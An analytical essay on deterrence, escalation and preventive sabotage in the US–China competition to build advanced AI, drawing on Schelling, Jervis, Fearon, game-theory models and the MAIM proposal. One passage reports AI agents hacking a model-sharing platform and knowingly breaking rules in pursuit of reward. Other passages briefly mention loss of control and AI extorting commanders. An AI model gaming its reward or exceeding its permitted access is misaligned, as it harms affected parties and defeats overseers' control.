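# Deterrence and Crisis Escalation in the Competition to Build Advanced AI

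## What do deterrence and escalation mean when the contest is over AI development?

Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by convincing it that the act would fail or would bring it more harm than benefit. Escalation is the growth of a conflict past a point that at least one side considers important. Both ideas are old, but strategists worked them out in detail during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and had to learn to distinguish threats that would prevent war from those that might start one.

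In the 2020s analysts applied this vocabulary to the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or far exceeds human abilities, though the nuclear terms fit only in part. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead from such a system may threaten, sabotage or attack the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

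### Threats and assurances

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains. Brookings' *Taiwan and the dangerous illogic of deterrence by denial* describes both options for the United States, which can try to convince China either that it would lose a fight for the island or that even a victory would do it too much harm. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 study from the research organisation RAND, reports that some classic theorists think denial is more persuasive. An attacker can see the forces standing in its way, but it has to guess whether the defender would carry out a punishment. In practice, most states mix the two.

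The problem of credibility is whether an adversary will believe a threat. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observes that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but the French did doubt that the United States would launch its missiles to defend France. A country has to work to make others believe it will fight for anything beyond its homeland. Schelling's remedy is often to give up options. For example, an army that has burned the bridge behind it can't retreat, so it no longer has to persuade anyone that it will stand and fight.

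Schelling also separates deterrence from what he calls compellence, which means making someone act, or stop what he is already doing. One can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, one has to start something unpleasant, keep it up until the other side gives way, set a deadline, and make clear how much is enough. The AI projects that worry rivals are already running, so halting them requires compellence, and a demand to stop and stay stopped is much harder to define or enforce than a demand not to start.

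Either kind of threat needs an accompanying assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes he will be safe if he stands still. Schelling writes in the chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour. He says he relied at home on the vague threat of a father's anger, until one child told another that "Daddy's mad already" and the threat no longer depended on how they behaved. Between armed states the same failure is dangerous, because a government that expects an attack whatever it does has a strong reason to strike first. In an AI race, the assurance would have to be something like "if you hold back, we will not use the pause to overtake you."

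### Why states that want safety still fight

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to strike, and preventively when it fears what its rival will be able to do later, once it has grown stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise. Such proposals stem from a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves.

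The security dilemma in Jervis's title is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if no state is an aggressor. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy that large could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany. How severe the dilemma is depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

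It also depends on how much a state would suffer by coming second. Jervis cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Much of the present dispute about racing to advanced AI is over the same question of whether a country could survive a rival's lead.

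Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. In the summer of 1914, it existed at sea but not on land. The armies on each side believed that moving first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other believed it too, so waiting looked reckless. The navies prepared to defend, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications had removed the advantage of striking first. The generals were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but their expectations still made the crisis unstable. Mistaken expectations about advanced AI could have the same effect, and nobody has yet seen it at work as a weapon.

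### How a conflict grows

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph written for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold a participant considers significant. Because these thresholds are subjective, one side can cross one without knowing it.

Sometimes a state crosses a threshold deliberately. In the First World War, Germany knew that unrestricted submarine warfare broke the accepted rules, but adopted it in the hope of a decisive advantage. Instead, the United States entered the war against it. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as so serious. In 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea, and their leaders considered and dismissed the chance that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise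 that the warning had failed to get through. The threshold was hard to identify even in hindsight. Historians long thought that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, triggered the intervention, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel, far to the south.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that no leader ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised operation. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The British raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

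Different kinds of escalation need different remedies, and *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that these remedies can work against each other. A threat may stop a deliberate escalation, but it has no effect on a government that doesn't know it is crossing a line. That government needs information about where the line is. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and clear orders. Measures that deter an enemy can make accidents more likely, and a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step, such as notification, that reduces secrecy and misunderstanding without limiting capabilities) can look like reluctance to fight and encourage the enemy to press harder.

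There is some reason not to overstate the role of blunders. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an MIT article, points out that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Korea fits that claim, because although misjudgement brought the Chinese leaders to a decision, they still made it themselves.

### What the rivals are building

The most advanced AI requires specialised chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a large share of them are made in Taiwan. This ties the AI contest to a territorial dispute that could start a war on its own. Chips are very hard to manufacture, and a rival cannot copy them as it would copy software. But they are small enough to smuggle, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track them, following the logic once applied to uranium.

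Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A satellite can photograph the buildings, but the pictures do not show whether the chips inside are processing customers' questions or carrying out a training run, the long process of adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well.

Once the run is over, those numbers are the model's weights. They are a computer file, so a thief who copies the file has the model, and the owner still has it too. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it did. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The model could also survive an attack that wrecked a data centre, if its owner kept a copy somewhere else.

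Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human work, is the hardest part of the contest to see from outside because it can happen in existing buildings. The worry is a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the better AI speeds it up further, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) arrives soon after. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do. If the loop ran fast, one state might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would slow their effect on the economy.

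### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Private companies finance the leading AI projects and sell the results to the public, whereas a government built the first atomic bomb. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares the two technologies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most valuable tasks as well as people can. Vaynman and Volpe observe that nuclear technology is specialized and uses infrastructure that outsiders can observe, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. This is the bad case in Jervis's scheme, where no one can distinguish a defensive build-up from an offensive one.

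Progress in AI is also hard to measure. Spies cannot count AI as easily as they count missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect governments to disagree about who is ahead and perhaps to enter a war with both sides confident of winning. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would ever let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. Nobody could test such a strike in the real world, he argues, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. His argument about the technology is strong, but it is less reassuring about how leaders would behave. As Karl Mueller says in the same volume, stability depends on what leaders believe, and a false belief in a coming knockout blow could prompt an attack as well as a true one.

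Sarah Kreps concludes that the danger lies in the murky period before AGI and that a faster, more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but rivals under pressure have good reasons to hide their work.

Brundage's worry points to a third difference, which is that an AI system might do harm while its makers are still building it. A nuclear warhead, accidents aside, does harm only when somebody uses it. AI development carries this risk because training rewards behaviour that only approximates what people want, and capable systems find other ways to get the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly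 break rules in pursuit of reward. A threat to retaliate against the use of a weapon cannot prevent harm that occurs before anyone uses it. A careless project also endangers the country that runs it as well as everyone else, which gives rivals a shared interest in safety but also another motive to interfere.

Finally, there is no agreed threshold in AI development. The use of a nuclear weapon is about as clear a threshold as war provides, but AI improves by degrees, and the names for its supposed milestones are loosely defined. Kreps and colleagues did not ask the contributors to their collection to use a particular definition of AGI, and a few researchers maintain that it has already arrived. Since September 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

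Schelling illustrates how a vague prohibition erodes with the example of a child at the water's edge, who wades in, then goes a little deeper, and before long has his parents calling to him not to swim out of sight. A government that wanted to announce a red line in AI development, meaning an act to which it would respond forcefully, would face the same difficulty, because no single model is likely to be so much better than the last that it seems worth a war.

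### The competition in late 2026

The United States leads in AI and China is second. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them in September 2026 as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

AI capabilities have grown faster than forecast. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. By 2026, many people expected AGI within a decade, according to Rendall and colleagues. Rising investment helped make this growth possible. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade.

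In September 2026, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", which is the position the hydrogen bomb's advocates took. He insists that the United States is leading and will go on leading. In its latest five-year plan, China's government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". After General Secretary Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, China said in its statement that AI must stay under human control, and the United States used its own to announce a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party's rule as well as to international stability.

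A country can want to lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race. If they are right, American leaders who act as though China were already racing could provoke the race they fear.

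## When would a state attack a rival's AI project rather than fall behind?

An attack on another country's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Both governments would know this, so there ought to be some deal that each prefers to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) makes this argument about war in general, then asks why sensible governments might still fail to agree on a deal. They may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets and reasons to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, meaning that a government can't credibly promise to keep the deal later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this can lead to war when a large, rapid shift in power is coming.

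### Why a rising state cannot always buy peace

Suppose a declining state and a rising state are dividing a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. The winner of a war this year would get both prizes, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning, so it expects 110 from war (0.6 × 200 − 10). Next year, its chance of winning a war over the second prize will be only 10 percent, so its threat to fight will be worth nothing (0.1 × 100 − 10).

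To keep the peace, the rising state could hand over the whole of this year's prize, but that is only 100, 10 less than the declining state expects from war. The rising state would willingly promise the missing 10 out of next year's prize, but by then nothing would force it to keep that promise. The declining state therefore attacks, even though war leaves the two states with 20 less to share. If the declining state's chance of winning would fall only to 30 percent, it could still extract 20 next year, and a peaceful deal worth 120 would be better for it than war.

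A state close to superintelligence might offer its rival access to the technology, or promise to leave the rival's government and territory alone. The rival would have to rely on that promise after losing the power to enforce it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That help could come too late, since a state that is behind has to decide, before its rival finishes building AGI, whether to attack.

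### The point at which an attack looks worthwhile

A simple formula shows how a worried government might reason. It attacks if

q × e × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, e is the chance that an attack prevents this, L is the loss if it happens, and C is the expected cost of attacking.

Suppose a state stands to lose 100, an attack has an even chance of preventing that loss, and attacking brings its own loss of 13. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever q, the probability of the larger loss without an attack, is above 0.26. Leaders who put q at 0.3 expect an attack to save 15, more than the 13 they would lose by attacking, so they attack. Leaders who put it at 0.2 expect to save only 10, so they wait. Probably no intelligence service could tell 0.2 from 0.3 for an event that has never happened, so two governments with the same information could easily make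 opposite decisions.

| Case | Attack pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| L = 100, e = 0.5, C = 13 | 0.26 |
| Loss twice as large (L = 200) | 0.13 |
| Attack half as likely to work (e = 0.25) | 0.52 |
| Higher risk of general war (C = 23) | 0.46 |
| Attack very unlikely to work (e = 0.1) | never |

Signs of a breakthrough would raise q, and a state's confidence that it could catch up would lower it. The chance that an attack succeeds, e, is highest when the project depends on a few known buildings, though copies of a model's weights might survive even a successful strike. The loss, L, depends on what the rival would do with its advantage and how well the weaker state could still resist.

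Most of the attacker's expected loss is likely to come from escalation. The 13 in the example could be 3 for the operation plus 10 for a 10 percent chance of a general war, which would be a loss of 100. If the risk of that war doubles, the expected loss rises to 23. Covert sabotage might seem to carry a much smaller expected loss than a missile strike. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a threat to retaliate is hard to make credible when an attack is limited or deniable.

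Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups, which fit the formula well. A state can protect its project, which lowers e, or threaten retaliation, which raises C. It can also offer reassurance and rewards, such as transparency or shared technology, so that the rival has less to fear from leaving the project alone.

The formula leaves out the value of waiting. A government that believes q is 0.3 might still hold off if it could attack just as well next year, because it would know more by then. But if the rival had started moving its chips into bunkers, an attack next year would be less likely to work, and the government would have a reason to hurry. A protective measure that makes a country safer once complete could therefore raise the risk of attack while it is being built.

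### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents a framework for judging how strongly AGI would tempt leaders to attack. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables from the version RAND published.

One variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think the first mover's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they may feel they have time to catch up. In the formula, this variable affects both q and L.

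The effectiveness of the available methods corresponds to e, and their cost to C. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. As for cost, leaders would have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war, which might ruin them as surely as losing the race.

The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or fear that it will make excessive demands once it is stronger, even if it never invades. A shift in power isn't enough by itself to cause an attack. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without going to war, partly because it did not expect the Americans to threaten its survival. The United States and China trust each other much less, and they already disagree about Taiwan.

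In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. They kept both judgements when they revised the abstract.

The finding about monopolies is surprising, because most discussion is about a laggard attacking. One likely explanation is that a state with AGI would already know what the technology was worth, and might have better weapons. A state without it would be guessing about the danger, and would be attacking a rival that was about to become stronger. Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union also came when only the United States had the bomb. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", September 2026) reported another suggestion that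 the leader attack the follower, in which a US expert proposed targeted military strikes on data centres to stop China from reaching superintelligence.

"Low in absolute terms" is a judgement from scenarios, and there is no record of attacks on AI projects to check it against. It also depends on what leaders believe, which could change quickly. Clark sees a problem for people who advise governments. Explaining to leaders how powerful AGI could be seems plainly better than leaving them uninformed, but the leaders who accept the explanation are also the most likely to consider an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a hint of this from a RAND exercise, in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

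Uncertainty about what AGI will do could make an attack more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that this uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong. The same uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

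### Racing and sabotage in game theory

The discussion so far has treated the rival's project as fixed, but the rival also makes choices, partly based on what it expects the other side to do. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models these choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray.

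In the model, two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, even if the slower country wins, because of dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

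The result depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected winnings a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back, is larger than c. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25 percent chance of winning. The gain is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is small and when it is large.

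| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, shared cost 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, shared cost 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Hold back, shared cost 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, shared cost 30 | 50 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 by both holding back. With a cost of 30, a country does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is accelerating or holding back. Economists call this a coordination game, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries in it need a way to verify each other's restraint.

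*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. It finds that a greater risk of catastrophe enlarges the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players rush to deploy a technology they expect to do more harm than good. Every player bears the risk whoever deploys first, so it does not affect the choice between going first and going second. The same is true in the right-hand column of the table, where accelerating is better by 20 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30. In both models, then, a government that is sure its rival will race has no reason to stop. Danger can restrain a government only if it thinks its rival may hold back.

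So it matters whether the rival really is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that the incentives favour racing only if the opponent races too. The paper cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supports the view that it is in such a race.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose over repeated rounds, any of which may bring AGI and end the game. In rounds without AGI, the countries earn ordinary returns from their current systems. Restraint is easier to sustain when these returns are good and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Cooperation is therefore hardest when AGI seems close, which is also when it matters most. In the version with a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 10 if AGI arrives (70 instead of 60). If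 each country commits to one pace and the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, ordinary returns have to be only about 1.1 higher per round at the baseline pace than when accelerating to outweigh that gain. If the chance is 50 percent, they have to be 10 higher.

A country could also punish a rival for accelerating by doing the same from then on. Fear of this may keep both from accelerating, but only if each can detect what the other is doing.

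*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage as an option in a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when the two countries play only once, the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Neither can improve its position by giving up sabotage alone, so each sabotages the other and both lose growth they could have had.

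Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the competitive incentives and makes the situation less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' account, by contrast, repetition can support restraint. In game theory, repetition does not reliably lead to cooperation. If players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. When Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, cooperation to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading becomes possible again.

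These results follow from payoffs that the modellers chose rather than measured. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, which they list as a limitation. They note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, while China cares more about putting them to use. If so, China might lose less by coming second than the model assumes.

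### Would a lead be decisive?

All of these arguments depend on how much a country would gain from leading in AI. If a lead would let it dominate the others, even a small chance of that could justify great risks. But attacking a nuclear power would make very little sense if the lead would bring only faster growth and better weapons for a time.

A country might gain a decisive lead by automating AI research. In the 2023 survey of experts, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary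 progress. AI workers can also be copied, so the leading country could have far more researchers than its rivals, as well as better ones.

Such a country might use its lead against its rival's nuclear forces. A nuclear power is safe from conquest as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back, which is called second-strike capability. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that lets nothing through. AI could also help an attacker break into the systems leaders use to command their forces, perhaps undetected.

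Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the most detailed reply. He argues that because nuclear weapons let a state destroy another's population without first defeating its army, the size of a state's economy now matters much less to its survival. North Korea's economy is minuscule and the United States has thousands more warheads, but the United States can't safely invade North Korea and has not managed to make it give up its weapons programme. Fearon infers that even enormous growth from AGI would give a country little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear rival. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the winner is the side willing to run the greater risk, which may not be the stronger side.

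To escape this, the leading state would need to disarm its rival in one blow or defend itself almost perfectly. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden weapons stores at nearly the same time. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all.

The chances might not be independent, though, because a single intrusion into a command system could disable many weapons at once. This makes cyberattack the most worrying route. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks much more rigorously than they do now, and that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or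 extort the people in the chain of command.

A perfect defence seems even harder to Fearon, because the other side can choose new ways to deliver its bombs. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If AI made submarines easy to find in the ocean, they could hide in large lakes. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and Fearon asks why a desperate state could not do the same with small nuclear devices.

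This argument that nuclear deterrence would survive in some form is persuasive but not very comforting. The world would be much more dangerous than it is now if states hid bombs in each other's cities, and Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could bring new risks. Countermeasures also take time. Fearon replies that the attacker's inventions would too, because factories have to build them and soldiers have to learn to use them. That holds for submarines and missile defences, but it's weaker for software, which a state can use much sooner after inventing it.

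Fearon argues that if AGI could do anything at all, racing to build it first would make no sense, because no country could trust its own leaders with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Anyone who justifies a race with the most extreme forecasts therefore has to explain why the winner would be safe.

Even leaving nuclear weapons aside, a better model does not turn directly into military power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that because war is so competitive, enemies adapt, which limits even a perfect intelligence's chance of an easy victory. It concludes that attacks over AGI development are unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026),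 in *The Race to What?*, thinks this claim is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics would stop mattering.

A lead might also be short. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the Americans go first and then follow fast. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expects China to track American development closely, because American projects probably won't be secure enough to keep it out. Tracking would help China catch up, but it would also help China notice if it wasn't catching up. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism probably makes a Chinese attack less likely for now,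 but if it proved wrong, China could discover the danger late and have little time to choose a response.

The evidence against total domination is stronger than the evidence against a serious loss. Fearon himself thinks AGI could improve the targeting of conventional weapons enough to help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would matter a great deal to both countries without threatening either one's survival. In the formula, such a loss (L) is well below 100, while the cost of attacking a nuclear power is still high. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand new AI-enabled threats, however the technology develops. If that worked, it would make L smaller still.

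For two countries with secure nuclear forces, a preventive attack on an AI project would usually be a mistake, but leaders could still make it. Fearon considers a premeditated nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will shoot first. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. A leader who thinks the deterrent will work this year but not in five years has a reason to act now, even if the threat to the deterrent is imaginary.

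## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

A government might give up on building superintelligence if it expected its rivals to wreck the project first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, built a strategy on that expectation in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes down to five premises:

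1. A state that built superintelligence alone would threaten the survival of its rivals. It could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and the system could destroy them if it didn't.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it.
4. They would rather disable it than live with the danger.
5. A state that is thinking of racing expects all this, and so holds back.

The first four could be true without the fifth. Rivals would then be sabotaging a project that they had failed to deter.

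Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the premises against critics. They expect the danger to come from fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They also argue that rivals could stop a project, since data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily and security at most AI companies is lax. The second and third premises are both open to dispute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proponents acknowledge, and a well-protected project might survive an attack. Even if both premises hold, it is uncertain whether governments would carry out sabotage and whether the threat of it would deter a competitor.

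Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear superpower going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

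The proposal's escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. IAPS adds other rungs, including the assassination of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the continent.

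*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for having an escalation ladder. Starting with mild measures gives the racer a chance to back down, and it lets the saboteur find out whether those measures are enough. If they aren't, the saboteur has to escalate or give up.

### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents more cautiously expected it to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. The two statements are consistent if the first is about vulnerability. Projects in both countries may well be open to sabotage already, but this deters nobody until leaders know about the vulnerability and believe a rival would exploit it.

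In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay of February 2026, Mazarr judged that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* said that the United States still lacked a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI, and called this a "significant gap".

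*We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports one statement that comes closer to the first premise. In September, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That is a real grievance, but it falls well short of a belief that American AI threatens China's survival. President Trump talks about winning the race, which a leader who expected sabotage would be unlikely to do. MAIM is therefore better understood as a forecast and a proposal than as a description of current policy.

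### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Unlike MAD, which is deterrence by punishment, MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, with a threat of punishment at the top of the escalation ladder.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
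| What prompts a response | A nuclear attack | A project that rivals consider a threat |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Delays or disables the project |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its population | Its AI projects |
| What each side must protect | Weapons for striking back | Ways to reach the other's projects |

Early sabotage could prevent an AI system from escaping everyone's control or a state from gaining a decisive advantage. Retaliation would be useless in the first case and might be impossible in the second. The drawback is that MAIM requires states to attack before anyone has attacked them. Mazarr says that it "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

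Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They call this pre-emption, although an attack on an unfinished project would usually be called preventive. The comparison is also less encouraging than they suggest, because if Iran's programme has to be stopped by force, the threat of force did not deter it.

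Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) lists seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence effective. They argue that MAIM clearly lacks four of them, including certainty about who carried out an attack and a shared understanding of the rules, and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because mutual assured destruction worked even though its own assumptions were often strained. They add that it has had to last for generations, whereas MAIM only needs to hold for some years, until states can set up something easier to verify. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, but MAIM still has to give a state racing to build superintelligence some reason to stop.

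*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses a deeper difference in a formula. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if success would be worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance of success, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Suppose that I is 5 and π is 0.5. Success then has to be worth more than 110 if D is 100, and more than 1,010 if D is 1,000, so more terrible retaliation is a stronger deterrent.

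For a race in which the loser gets nothing, the equivalent threshold is I/π, or 10 in this example. The damage from a misaligned AI, D, drops out of the threshold because both states suffer it.

A threat of sabotage would restore some of the missing deterrent, because sabotage would hurt the racer but not a state that holds back. The model's remedy, private liability for whoever deploys unsafe AI, works in a similar way. But that liability must reach twice the cost of the catastrophe to remove the incentive to deploy a system expected to do more harm than good.

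### What a racer would weigh

Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 to the state that wins it, that a project costs 5, and that a state has a 30 percent chance of winning if its rivals leave it alone. The project's expected return is 30, for a net gain of 25. If sabotage stops the project half the time, the expected return falls to 15 and the net gain to 10. The state still goes ahead unless it also expects to lose more than 10 from punishment.

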